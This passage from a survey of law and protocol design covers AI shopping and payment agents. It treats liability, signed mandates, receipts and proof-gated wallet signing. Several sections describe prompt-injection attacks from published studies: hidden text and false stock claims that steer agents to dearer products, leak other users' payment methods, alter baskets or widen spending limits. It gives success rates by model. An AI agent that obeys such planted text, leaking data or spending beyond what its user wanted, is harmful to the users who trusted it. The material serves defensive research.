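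By default, each company bears the legal effects of what its own system does. The draft makes an exception for an "unexpected outcome", which the companies can define as an action outside the purposes stated in their contract, one the parties could not reasonably expect, or one that deviates from the settings the user chose. The last definition favors the manufacturer most and is the riskiest for the supplier, who may never have seen the settings.

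The draft has four options for what happens next:

- The user simply isn't bound.
- The user may object promptly, and the two companies review the action and can agree to set it aside.
- The user isn't bound but must give prompt notice, and may choose to accept the action instead.
- The user must give prompt notice, and if it doesn't, the action binds it.

The fourth view seems best. Under the first, the manufacturer could wait, then keep the contract if prices rose and disown it if they fell. The second gives the manufacturer little more than a right to ask. The third requires notice but doesn't specify what happens if none is given.

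### When an agent pays from a customer's account

Consumers who dispute a payment are better protected than companies that dispute a contract, but American protections may fail consumers when an agent is involved. Suppose Ana gives her agent her debit card details, and a hidden instruction on a web page leads the agent to buy a stranger a $300 gift card.

Regulation E, the US rule for debit cards and bank transfers, caps a consumer's loss from unauthorised transfers. *12 C.F.R. Part 205*, an older copy of the rule, defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it "without actual authority" and she got no benefit from it. It excludes transfers by a person to whom she gave the "access device", unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make them. An access device can be a card, a code or any other means of access to the account, according to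 the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator.

On the usual reading, the exception covers Ana's agent. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, concludes that the law presumes such a transfer is authorised even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. In a January 2026 white paper, the CBA, a trade association for consumer banks, also warned that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. But Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that AI agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under the same rule.

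They can disagree because the exception refers to a *person* who received the access device. If software is a tool and not a person, as the Ninth Circuit held under a different statute, the exception might not apply to it. That wouldn't necessarily help Ana, since a bank could reply that she initiated the transfer herself, using a tool. Her better argument is that the attacker initiated it. Regulation E's official commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the card from the consumer by fraud. But the attacker in this example never had the card details and only influenced the software that did.

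If Ana had used a credit card, Regulation Z would apply instead. Its test is whether the person who used the card had actual, "implied or apparent authority". Chargeflow (2026), a company that handles payment disputes, describes this test as untested for AI agents.

European law is more favourable to Ana. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and the bank can't prove consent merely by showing that someone used the payer's card details. If Ana consented to shoes under $150, she has a strong argument that she never consented to a $300 gift card. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. But it can refuse to bear the loss if she was grossly negligent with her security details, and it may well argue that she was, because she gave them to an agent. A signed mandate would help to prove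 what she allowed, but it wouldn't settle whether she was grossly negligent.

Regulators have done little to resolve this. As of November 2026, Chargeflow had found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents under either American regulation. New rules don't look imminent, because the bureau's 2026 agenda focuses more on reassessing existing regulations than expanding them, according to Venable (2026). In Britain, the Treasury has opened a consultation on agentic payments. According to Troy Mann of the payments company FIS, in PYMNTS's *Agentic Payments Are About to Break the Meaning of an Authorized Transaction* (2026), banks are preparing for disputes over who gave a machine permission to spend and whether the bank can prove it.

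### Mandato: a signature on the authority

If users are to answer for their agents, outsiders need proof that a user really did put the agent to work. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, proposes to get it from a legal institution that civil-law countries have long had. Under the Italian Civil Code, a person can give another a mandate to act in her name and on her behalf. Racioppi's version is a file with these parts:

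M = (id, P, A, Σ, Γ, V, D, σ_P)

Here *P* is the principal, *A* the agent, *Σ* the actions it may take, *Γ* conditions such as the time of day, *V* the period of validity and *D* the rules for delegating further. The principal's signature, *σ_P*, covers all of these and is a qualified signature in the target design. The manager makes it herself, so her sole control of the key is not in doubt, and she would find it hard to deny appointing the agent later.

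A proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, then checks every action against the mandate. The manager marks each type of action as automatic, as needing a person's confirmation or as forbidden. For the packaging contract, she could let the agent request quotes by itself but require confirmation before it accepts terms. The proxy doesn't use a language model for these decisions, and it refuses anything the mandate doesn't cover. It also logs each decision, and each log entry includes a hash of the previous one so that later tampering can be detected.

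Mandato also borrows the idea of ratification, in which a principal later approves an act that the agent had no authority to perform. If the proxy blocks a good offer because it exceeds a limit, the manager can sign an approval later. The log then contains both the refusal and her approval.

Much of this resembles the second view's signed limits, but Racioppi wants signing a mandate to be a legal act of delegation, which lawyers and auditors already know how to interpret. He concedes that this reading is "not settled doctrine" and that courts and scholars would have to confirm it. He also writes that "constraints bound authority, not judgment". The mandate might not have stopped clause 14, for example, because a limit on the price field doesn't catch it.

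Mandato, published in August 2026, proposes a system that is still being built and has not yet been evaluated. Racioppi plans to measure how much the proxy slows an agent down, whether the log misses any action when parts of the system fail, how long an outsider needs to check a million log entries, and how often people abandon a request for confirmation. The use of qualified signatures is also part of the roadmap.

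### Who should bear the loss

The strongest argument for the fourth view is that the other party can't see how the agent came to sign. The packaging company doesn't know what the manager typed, which model read it or what else that model had read that day. If the manufacturer could disown a contract by showing that its agent had misunderstood, no supplier could safely start production based on an agent's signature. The manufacturer could then also keep its agent's good bargains and call the bad ones errors.

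Making users answer for their agents gives them a reason to supervise. A manufacturer that knows it must honour clause 14 will choose its agent carefully, set tight limits and have someone read the long contracts. It can insure against the remaining risk. The rule also works with any technology, and it lets a small business with an open-source agent trade on the same terms as a customer of Oakline.

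These arguments are about losses that money can repair, and they are weaker in other cases. Knowing that a developer will answer for a patch is little help to a Linux maintainer if nobody has read the patch, because compensation doesn't remove a security hole from a billion devices. Similarly, the customer expecting boxes on 12 March would rather have the correct date than be able to hold someone responsible for a mistake.

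Even where money is enough, the loss can fall on the person least able to prevent it. Ana can't inspect a language model or recognise every hidden instruction on the pages her agent reads. Oakline knows far more about how its agents fail and can fix the fault for all its customers at once. If the law makes Ana pay, she has an incentive to supervise the agent but little ability to do it well, and Oakline has less incentive to fix the fault.

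Defenders reply that attribution determines only who is responsible to the shop. Ana can still seek compensation from Oakline, and UNCITRAL's Model Law deliberately preserves such claims. These claims may be of little use in practice. Proskauer found that the terms of early agent products generally disclaimed responsibility for what the products did, and even required users to cover claims arising from their use. Some of those terms may be unenforceable against consumers, but few people will go to court over a $300 gift card.

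A better reply is to keep the rule between buyer and seller, and separately regulate the relationship between the buyer and the company that supplies the agent. The European Law Institute's 2025 model rules on digital assistants for consumers do this, covering both the contract under which a company supplies the assistant and the contracts the assistant makes. A law could let Harbour rely on the signature while requiring Oakline to reimburse Ana when someone misleads its agent. Oakline would pass some of the cost on to its customers, but that would spread the loss among them, and Oakline would save money whenever it made the agent harder to fool.

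## Fifth view: the signature should also cover what the decision rested on

The outcome of the dispute over clause 14 depended on why the manufacturer's agent had accepted the clause. The signature on the contract can't show the reason, because it covers only the final wording.

The fifth view is that an agent's signature should also commit, in a form others can check, to the instructions the agent had, the evidence it relied on, or the effects its action will have. Copilot takes a small step towards this by linking its commits to its session logs.

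*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) defends the view by analogy with medicine. A doctor's prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a separate source, but nobody monitors the doctor's thoughts. An agent releasing new software could face a similar rule. It would first announce the release and receive a random identifier. It would then collect signed statements from three systems, one that tests the code, one that records reviews and one that scans for security holes. Each statement would include the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent couldn't reuse last week's test results.

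A separate program would check the signatures and apply a fixed policy. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, the tests must have passed and covered at least 80% of the code, two people must have approved the code, no reviewer's comment may remain open, and the scan must have found no serious security flaws. The agent still decides what to release and when, but it can't invent a test result because it doesn't have the testing system's key.

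### Instructions: the Delegation Receipt Protocol

When Ana signs limits for her shoe purchase, she doesn't see what Oakline has told the agent to do within them. Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, an individual's draft at the IETF, proposes that her signature cover both. Her purchase would start like this:

1. Oakline shows Ana the instructions it gives the agent, along with a proposed scope, a list of prohibitions and a time window.
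2. Ana signs a receipt containing the scope, the prohibitions, the time window and a hash of Oakline's instructions.
3. The receipt goes to an append-only log, which nobody can edit without leaving traces. The log returns a timestamp and proof that it has recorded the receipt.
4. Only then may the agent start.
5. Before each action, a program runs up to fifteen checks. One of them recalculates the hash of Oakline's current instructions and blocks the action if it differs from the one Ana signed.

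If Oakline adds a line on Tuesday telling its agents to prefer Northgate, the hash changes and the agent has to stop. Ana then has evidence of the change that doesn't depend on Oakline's records. But if the line was there from the start, she has signed it, quite possibly without reading it.

The receipt can also include a commitment to the model's state:

c = H(model name ‖ version ‖ H(instructions) ‖ H(settings) ‖ H(receipt))

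Here ‖ means joining the items end to end. If Oakline switches to another model or changes its settings, *c* changes and the program blocks the agent. If the only change is a version update by the model's provider, the default is to stop until Ana agrees to continue.

This formula uses the model's name and version, not the billions of numbers that make up the model, so it wouldn't reveal an update that left both labels alone. A stricter profile adds a measurement by secure hardware, but Nelson's prototype still simulates that hardware in software. (The draft also seems circular at this point. The receipt contains *c*, and *c* contains a hash of the receipt, so a programmer would have to calculate one of them without the other.)

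Ana signs before the agent has read any web pages, where an attacker would most likely hide an instruction. Nelson addresses this with an optional list of trusted sources, such as the user and the operator's instructions. The program rejects any action that came from another source. Something has to label each action with its source, and the program skips the check if the label is missing. Accurate labels are hard to produce for the same reason prompt injection is hard to prevent.

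### Current evidence: the Authority Protocol

A signed receipt may be out of date within days, for example because the manager who signed it has changed jobs or a supplier has appeared on a sanctions list. ChainIT, which sells identity and payment systems, therefore wants to check authority and evidence again each time somebody is about to rely on them. Its Authority Protocol, set out in *Provable Authority*, applies to people as well as agents.

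A verifier may use a stored report that nobody has withdrawn an authority, but only while the report is fresh:

time now − time of the report ≤ the shorter of two limits

One limit depends on the risk of the transaction and the other on the organisation's policy. Each piece of evidence, such as a sanctions check, also has its own maximum age. If a payment is irreversible or goes to a new supplier, the verifier must ask for the current status.

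If every condition holds, the system issues a credential that is valid for one transaction and lasts from a few seconds to a few minutes. The credential covers a hash of the payer, payee, account, amount, purpose and other details. Software at the payment system recalculates the hash from the instruction it is about to send, uses up the credential and submits the payment, so the agent never gets unrestricted access to the bank account.

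ChainIT gives the example of a finance director who lets an agent pay approved suppliers of cloud services up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month:

- The agent pays a routine $3,800 invoice without asking anyone.
- Later, with $5,000 left for the month, it submits two $4,000 payments at the same moment. If both simply read the balance, both would pass. The system instead sets aside $4,000 for one of them, which leaves $1,000, and refuses the other.
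- The agent then proposes a $50,000 payment to a new supplier. The director and a second approver must both approve the same hash. Their approval doesn't raise the agent's own limits.

A reservation like this would also stop two agents from jointly overspending Ana's budget. It works because every payment has to go through one system that keeps the count.

ChainIT lists several things the protocol can't prevent. An authorised person may approve a fraudulent invoice, an official source may supply wrong data, and an attacker may control the agent's software while the agent can still use its key. The company describes a design and gives no test results.

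### Effects: Proof-Gated Signing

In *Proof-Gated Signing*, by contrast, Ghosh (2026) ignores the agent's reasons. Ghosh assumes that an attacker can make the agent propose any transaction, and the method covers only what the transaction does to the owner's money.

It is designed for blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain together. A program stored on a blockchain can serve as a wallet that moves money only under certain conditions. An agent proposes a transaction, and a guard, ordinary software that holds the signing key, decides whether to sign it.

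Many wallets already simulate a transaction before signing and show the result. Ghosh's objection is that the transaction runs a little later, when conditions may have changed. Someone may have moved the market price, replaced the program the wallet is about to pay, or raised the fee on a token. Ghosh calls this state drift. The guard deals with it in five steps:

1. It runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain and records how each of the wallet's balances changes.
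2. It checks the result against the owner's policy, using a solver, a program that either proves a statement for every value in a range or finds a counterexample.
3. It calculates the worst balances it is prepared to accept, and has the solver prove that any outcome at least that good would satisfy the policy.
4. It signs the transaction together with these bounds.
5. The wallet runs the transaction and measures the actual balances. If any bound fails, it cancels everything, as though the transaction had never happened.

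For each asset *a*, let Δₐ be the change in the wallet's balance, pₐ the price, and πₐ the amount that reaches payees the owner has approved. The policy uses two quantities:

L = −Σ Δₐpₐ − Σ πₐpₐ

V = Σ (max(−Δₐ, 0) − πₐ)pₐ

*L* is the unexplained loss, meaning value that left the wallet without anything of equal value coming back or an approved payee receiving it. *V* is the total value that left the wallet, apart from approved payments. The transaction must satisfy

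L ≤ sV + f and L₀ + L ≤ B

where *s* is a permitted percentage, *f* a small fixed allowance, *L₀* the loss so far in this session and *B* the session's budget. In the experiments, *s* was 3%, *f* was $25 and *B* was $5,000. Other rules prevent payments to unapproved personal accounts, permissions that would let an untrusted program withdraw money later, changes in who owns the wallet's other programs, and movements of tokens without a known price.

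Ghosh's theorem guarantees that if the solver has completed its proof and the wallet doesn't cancel the transaction, the actual result satisfies the value policy at every price in the assumed range. Approved payees also receive at least the amounts credited to them, withdrawal permissions stay below their caps and ownership doesn't change. This holds whatever anyone else did on the blockchain between the check and the execution. The short proof relies on the wallet making its measurements within the same indivisible transaction, so nobody can change anything in between.

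### A swap in numbers

Suppose an agent is about to exchange 10,000 digital dollars for ether, a cryptocurrency, at $2,500 each. At that price the dollars would buy 4 ether, but the simulation shows 3.98 after fees. With the settings from the experiments, the guard allows either price to be wrong by up to 0.5% and accepts up to 1% less ether than the simulation showed.

| | Simulated result | Worst result the wallet accepts |
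|---|---|---|
| Ether received | 3.98 | 3.9402 |
| Loss at the expected prices | $50.00 | $149.50 |
| Loss if both prices are wrong in the worst direction | $149.75 | $248.75 |
| Permitted loss at those worst prices | $326.50 | $326.50 |

The worst acceptable loss is below the permitted one, so the guard signs on condition that the wallet receives at least 3.9402 ether. If an attacker then pushes up the price of ether so that the swap would yield only 3.5, the wallet cancels it and loses only the network fee. A guard that relied on the simulation alone would have cost the owner about $1,200.

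The policy doesn't test whether the owner wanted ether. If hidden text led the agent to exchange all her savings for ether at a fair price, the loss *L* would be small, and the transaction could satisfy every rule.

### Results in 260 scenarios

Ghosh tested the guard on a simulated blockchain, with a wallet that held about $1.85 million. The test included 140 harmful scenarios, ten for each of 14 kinds of attack, and 120 harmless ones. A scenario counted as harmful if, without any defence, attackers gained more than a dollar, the wallet lost more than a dollar to an account nobody can use, or an attacker took over the wallet's vault. Ghosh compared the guard with a list of approved programs and payees, and with a version of the guard that simulated transactions and applied the policy but set no bounds for the wallet to enforce.

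| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented (of 140) | Harmless scenarios passed (of 120) | Attackers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 120 | $12.18 million |
| Approved list | 100 | 100 | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy only | 81 | 117 | $855,000 |
| Proof-Gated Signing | 131 | 117 | $42,000 |

The difference between the last two rows comes entirely from the 50 scenarios with state drift. Simulation alone missed all of them, and the approved list missed 40. With the full method, the wallet cancelled 40 of the transactions, and in the other 10 the attacker could read the bounds but found no profitable attack within them. That result depends partly on the fees and the size of the market in the test. In general, an attacker who knows the bounds could take roughly the 1% that the tolerance allows.

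The nine attacks that succeeded were all slow drains. In each, the agent made 20 to 30 swaps with an attacker's exchange that underpaid by about 1.8% each time. The policy allows a loss of that size, which is $180 on a $10,000 swap. Only the session budget limited the total losses, to between $4,530 and $4,760, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without a guard. An attacker who can start a new session gets a new budget.

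A smaller budget would also block more harmless transactions, because ordinary trading costs count as losses. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 harmless transactions each, and 183 of the 200 passed. In three of the sessions, the budget ran out after 23 to 31 transactions. The three harmless scenarios that failed in the main test were swaps of more than $100,000 with an acceptable actual cost but an unacceptable worst-case cost.

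Ghosh designed both the guard and the attacks, and warns that 93.6% is the success rate on this suite, not an estimate for real attacks. Measuring harm by the attackers' balances rather than by the policy makes the test fairer, but it can't show how well the guard would handle attacks its designer hadn't thought of. An independent audit found such an attack against the first version. The guard counted the full amount the agent meant to pay as an approved payment, even if the token's owner took a large fee from it. Ghosh then had the wallet check what the payee received. Without that check, all ten attacks of this kind succeeded.

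The added delay and fees seem reasonable for large transactions. The guard typically took less than a fifth of a second, and the wallet's extra work would add about $0.10 to $3 in fees on Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, depending on how busy the network is.

The guarantee requires that only the guard can use the key, and it doesn't cover messages signed outside the blockchain. Some tokens let an owner authorise a withdrawal by signing such a message. If other software can use the key to sign messages, money could still be withdrawn even though the guard protects the key for transactions.

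### A hash identifies a model but doesn't vouch for it

Proof-Gated Signing needs no information about the model. Designs that do cover the model prove less to the verifier than they may seem to. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that a record of where an agent came from and how it was built cannot prove why it acts as it does. Nelson similarly writes that a commitment to the model's state doesn't prove that the model is safe or correctly configured. If Ana's agent bought bad shoes, a matching hash would show only that it was the agent she had approved.

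Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger kind of evidence in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They ran an agent and a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's inputs and answers, inside secure hardware that signs a statement of exactly which code ran. The statement exposed every attempt they made to alter the guardrail, the answer or the statement itself.

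The guardrail was much less reliable than the proof that it had run. It recognised only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged as unsafe was safe. Users have to know which guardrail to expect, so its code must be public, which lets a dishonest developer search for ways around it. The hardware also made the system about 34% slower on average, and the server cost 18 times as much per hour as a basic one. Jin and colleagues conclude that nobody should advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

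### Can an agent report what it relied on?

An agent could instead sign a list of the evidence behind its decision. This would help the manufacturer and the packaging company a lot, if the list were accurate.

Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, tested this on a model that built a database from 300 medical abstracts. For each item, the model recorded which sources would be enough to support it. Choudhary then removed some sources, including 61 abstracts of papers that journals had retracted, and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. When the model kept one list of sources for a whole summary, its record was wrong about two-thirds of the time, almost always because it claimed support that was no longer there. With a separate list for each sentence, the record was right for 100% of sentences in one test and 88% in another. (The first result rests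 on only 32 summaries.)

Running the model again later can't replace a record made at the time. Two databases that the model built from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, about five times the number that changed when Choudhary left out the retracted papers. So if the packaging dispute reaches a court, giving the agent the contract again won't establish why it accepted clause 14. A record of the agent's sources for each clause, made at the time, would be better evidence, although the signature would prove only that the agent had listed those sources, not that its decision rested on them.

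### Logs and privacy

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's requests keep these records, rather than the agent's operator. Figuera argues that an operator's log is weak evidence about the operator's own agent, because the operator or a compromised agent can change it. Under this proposal, Harbour Shoes would sign a receipt for each request from Ana's agent, encrypt it so that only Ana could read it, and publish it in a public log.

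Encryption hides the contents of the receipt, but anyone reading the log can still see which service signed and a reference to the agent's access token. If the agent uses the same token at several shops, the log reveals a pattern of visits. The owner also can't be sure of finding every receipt, since the log's operator may withhold some and an agent that acts elsewhere leaves none. Shops have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

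Operators may not want to publish their instructions in Nelson's log. They can instead publish just the hash, as long as Ana can check the text when she asks for it. That protects Oakline's secrets, but it leaves Oakline in control of the text Ana would need in a dispute.

### Why contracts and emails are harder

Proof-Gated Signing works because of unusual features of blockchains. The guard can run a transaction in advance on an exact copy of the system, express the result in money, and have the wallet cancel the transaction if the real result is worse than the predicted one.

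None of this is possible with the packaging contract. Its effects take a year to appear and depend on whether the supplier raises the price. A program could calculate what a higher price would cost the manufacturer, but only if it had identified that clause 14 allows the increase. The sales manager's email doesn't measurably change any balance, and she can't cancel it once the customer has planned around 12 March.

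For acts like these, evidence from independent sources is more promising than a simulation. The factory's planning system could sign a statement that the order will be ready by 12 March, valid for an hour and for this message only. The mail server could refuse to send the email without that statement. The customer would then know that the date came from the factory's schedule.

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that such a statement shows what the planning system reported, not that the report is true, and that the facts may change before anyone acts on it. A company also has to decide which acts require evidence and who can supply it. That is fairly easy for tests, stock levels and delivery dates, but no system can certify that clause 14 is acceptable to the manufacturer. The manufacturer's lawyer could certify it, but then a person would be approving the contract, as in the first view.

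## Do signed limits hold when the agent has been misled?

AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on the user's signed limits to keep the worst effects of prompt injection "strictly bounded".

That promise can hold and still offer little protection if the limits are loose. It also covers only harm done through a mandate. In 2026, four research teams looked for both kinds of gap.

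### The first trials

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, January 2026) describes an attack on a shopping agent that the researchers had built on AP2 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. The agent's only task was to find basketball shoes for outdoor use. When the researchers hid instructions in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten runs. In six of those runs, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. Ten runs without the hidden text produced no such rankings.

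In another ten runs, a dishonest user tried to get the agent to reveal other customers' data. This worked twice, and the agent made a partial attempt three more times. With so few runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%.

Neither experiment tested signed limits. The agent worked in the mode where the user must approve the finished purchase, even of a product the agent ranked first. The trial confirmed the AP2 designers' assumption that an attacker can mislead the agent before anyone signs.

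A month later, in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) looked at what can go wrong after signing. They found that version 0.1 of AP2 didn't require verifiers to remember which mandates they had already accepted, so someone could replay a valid mandate by presenting it again. This can happen without an attacker, because an agent that gets no answer may try again.

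Lan and colleagues proposed two checks. The mandate would contain a hash of its context, which the verifier recalculates from the request it has received:

c = H(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope)

The mandate would also contain a nonce, a value the verifier accepts only once. Both the context check and the nonce check are needed. If a thief copies a mandate meant for Harbour Shoes and takes it to Northgate Sports first, the nonce is still unused, so only the context check can reject it. If the agent sends the same mandate to Harbour twice, the context matches both times, so only the nonce check can reject the second use.

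In a simulation, a verifier with both checks stopped every attack and took about 3.8 milliseconds per request. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers also wrote the verifier they compared it with, which checked only signatures and expiry times. The attacks they tested were also exactly the ones their two checks rule out.

The verifier also stores each nonce for only 60 seconds and rejects mandates older than that. This works for a payment the user has just approved, but Ana's open mandate for the shoes lasts 48 hours. In a ten-second run at 10,000 requests a second, the stored nonces took up about 12 megabytes. Storing nonces for 48 hours at that rate would take roughly 200 gigabytes, which a company handling so many payments could afford.

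AP2 0.2 closes part of this gap by tying each closed mandate to one checkout and each open mandate to one agent's key. But Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't help if someone manipulates a legitimate agent into obtaining a valid mandate for the wrong purpose.

### Widening the limits before the user signs

In August, *Beyond the Mandate* examined version 0.2 and listed 48 threats. The researchers scored each one by averaging a standard severity score with a score for risks specific to agents, then taking off 3% because nobody had seen the attacks in real use. For example, misleading the agent through the material it reads before signing scored

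0.97 × (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 = 7.2

Eight threats reached 7.0, the threshold for a high rating, in at least one type of deployment. Replay or reuse of a mandate scored below that, at 6.3 for a single agent and 6.7 for several agents working together. Such scores involve a lot of judgement, but eight outside experts who rated a sample of the threats chose the same severity band 92.5% of the time.

No complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so the researchers built their own and staged five attacks that covered all eight high-rated threats. The most relevant one starts with a user who wants a camera for at most $50:

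1. Part of the agent is supposed to warn the user if the proposed limits are looser than her request. An ill-judged update has weakened that rule.
2. The merchant's terms and price quote suggest that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and they don't name a payee.
3. The agent drafts an open mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on who receives the money.
4. The trusted surface presents the extra $30 as headroom. The user sees no warning and signs.
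5. The merchant charges $80 for the camera, and every check passes.

The signed limit held, but it was the wrong limit. The researchers' main remedy is for the trusted surface to show the exact maximum, display a plain notice if the agent may pay any recipient, and reject a ceiling above the user's own figure. That last check requires the user's figure. If the figure comes from the agent, the attacker may be able to change it too, so the safest design is for the user to type the maximum directly on the trusted surface.

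The other four attacks targeted the systems around the mandate, so a tighter spending limit would not have prevented them. In one, a merchant got the credential provider to carry out operations reserved for someone else. In another, a merchant obtained a payment token that belonged to a rival's customer. A third attacker downgraded a session to version 0.1, which lacks the newer replay protection. In the last, a fraudster with a stolen card had his own agent report low risk and a completed identity check, so the payment companies skipped the real check.

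The demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed. Each also depends on a weakness, such as the ill-judged update, that a careful company might not have.

### Three attacks with success rates

The most detailed measurements come from *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, September 2026), which ran Google's unmodified sample software for AP2 0.2 with 51 fictional users and a malicious merchant added. The paper uses the protocol's older names, in which the user signs an "intent mandate" for her goal and the merchant signs a "cart mandate" for the contents of the basket. Version 0.2 uses open and closed checkout mandates for roughly the same purposes.

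All three of their attacks use nothing but the text a merchant writes about its products:

| Attack | What the misled agent did | Model | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Looked up another user's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45 of 50 (90%) | 79–96% |
| Branded Whisper | Built a basket that didn't match the shop's listing, for example with an extra item or a changed price | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28 of 50 (56%) | 42–69% |
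| Selection Whisper | Chose a dearer product from the listing over a cheaper one that met the request | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66 of 90 (73.3%) | 63–81% |

The three rates aren't directly comparable. Selection Whisper succeeded only 23.3% of the time on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The other two rates come from a third round of rewording. Vault Whisper started at 32% and Branded Whisper at 14%, so the final rates show what a persistent attacker can achieve against an undefended agent.

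Vault Whisper and Branded Whisper both contain commands, and developers can train a model to ignore commands in product descriptions. Selection Whisper contains only a false statement, for example about whether a product is still available, which the agent takes as true and reasons from. Such a statement would be hard to filter out because honest shops routinely make the same kind.

Louck and colleagues tried Selection Whisper on seventeen Google models, and it succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time. More capable models were not reliably safer. It succeeded 61.9% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 67.1% with a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate was 41.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but only 1.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which tended to check the claim with the merchant, suggest a third product or decline to recommend the unfamiliar brand. Models can evidently learn to do this, although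 later versions may behave differently.

Vault Whisper produced an even wider spread of results. In a separate test of eight models, with 20 runs each, the leak rate ranged from 0% for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to 100% for Mistral Large 3. A shop or card network can't choose which model a customer's agent uses, so it can't rely on that model to resist the attack.

The researchers also tested Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the false claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it all eight times. When the assistant read a claim of this kind on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, depending on the wording. It never did so when the same page lacked the claim. Whatever protected the assistant from false claims in the chat didn't protect it from those on pages it fetched, and a shopping agent gets most of its information from such pages.

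### Which limits would have stopped them

The rates in the table don't measure how well signed limits work, because the agent had no signed limits. AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves the list of limits empty, and the software finds no violations when the list is empty. That is defensible if the user actually examines the finished basket, but risky if developers copy the sample and let the agent buy things alone.

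AP2's other sample agent, for purchases while the user is away, does set a list of permitted payees and a maximum amount. Louck and colleagues have not yet run Selection Whisper against it from start to finish. They did apply its two limits to recorded cases in which false claims had misled agents running on 27 different models:

| What the misled agent did | Cases | Effect of the limits |
|---|---|---|
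| Directed the payment to the attacker | 634 | The payee list stopped all of them |
| Accepted $401.35 for a product listed at $349 | 534 | A ceiling at the requested price stopped all of them |
| Added an unrequested item without changing the total | 597 | The ceiling stopped none |
| Chose a dearer product | 567 | A tight ceiling stopped all of them, but a generous one would let them through |

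This is the best evidence so far for the AP2 designers' claim. Simple limits on the payee and the amount stopped more than a thousand bad payments, no matter how the attacker had misled the agent.

A list of permitted items and quantities, like the one Ana signed, would also rule out the unrequested item. But only the merchant checks this list, and here the merchant is the attacker.

No signed limit helps against Vault Whisper, because the agent looks up payment methods before there is a basket, and so before there is a closed mandate to check. The person whose data leaks may never have signed anything. The leak reveals only a label such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", not the full card number. AP2's vendor accepted the report as a moderate-severity bug and was still working on it when Louck and colleagues published.

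### What A-VIP blocks, and what it can only show the user

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP, short for AP2 Verified-Intent Protection. It has a separate mechanism for each attack.

Against Vault Whisper, it stops the agent from naming a user. The agent sends the credential provider its session number, a hash of the basket and the merchant's identity. The provider works out from the login whose card to use, and returns a signed token:

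T = Sign(sk_P, session ‖ H(basket) ‖ merchant ‖ nonce ‖ expiry)

The provider accepts the token once, before it expires, and only from that merchant for that basket. A program checked every possible sequence of events in a small model with three users and three merchants, and found none that leaked another user's data. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary access check, which allows lookups only of the logged-in user, would also stop the leak. The token adds protection against reuse with another merchant or basket.

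To defend against the Branded Whisper attack, the agent's software records each product and price the shop displays. Every line of the final basket must match that record, the quantity can't exceed what the user asked for, the total must equal the sum of the lines, and the payee must be the shop that displayed the product. These checks blocked all seven kinds of altered basket in the tests. The researchers report that the checks raised no false alarms, because they compare numbers and identities and don't interpret text.

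Neither mechanism works against Selection Whisper. The basket contains a product that the shop displayed, at the price it displayed, so the checks correctly passed all 68 baskets from successful attacks. A-VIP instead asks the user to confirm if she hasn't set a budget and the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest product that meets her request.

That rule flagged all 68 baskets. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate purchases of a more expensive product where the user had not stated a budget, but none of the 8 where the user had. Louck and colleagues conclude that stating a budget removes the interruptions without weakening the protection. This seems right only for purchases above the budget. Their rule treats a budget as approval for everything below it, so a user who signs one would also turn off the warning for any overpriced product within that budget.

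### A purchase within every limit that Ana didn't want

Suppose Ana instead signs an open mandate for one pair of running shoes, from any of five models, at either shop, for at most $149.99. Harbour sells one of the models for $95 and another for $148. Its description of the $148 pair falsely suggests that the $95 pair is no longer available, and the agent buys the $148 pair.

The purchase passes all of Harbour's and the credential provider's checks, and Ana has paid $53 more than she needed to.

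If *c* is her ceiling and *p* the price of the pair she would otherwise have bought, then

extra cost ≤ c − p

which here is $54.99. Harbour took nearly all of it. A ceiling of $100 would have defeated the attack, but it would also have blocked an honest purchase at $120 if the $95 pair really had sold out.

Naming the exact shoe, as Ana did originally, protects her better than lowering the price ceiling. Harbour then can't steer the agent towards a more expensive model, and the most an attacker can do is keep the agent from finding a better price elsewhere. But people often use a shopping agent because they don't yet know which product they want.

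Under one of the other views, Ana would have to approve the final purchase. The trusted surface would accurately show her a $148 pair of shoes but not the $95 pair, so she would have to know or suspect that the cheaper pair was still on sale. Under another, the signature would also cover the evidence behind the decision, giving her a record of Harbour's false claim. That would help her get her money back, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the purchase.

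### One open mandate at two shops

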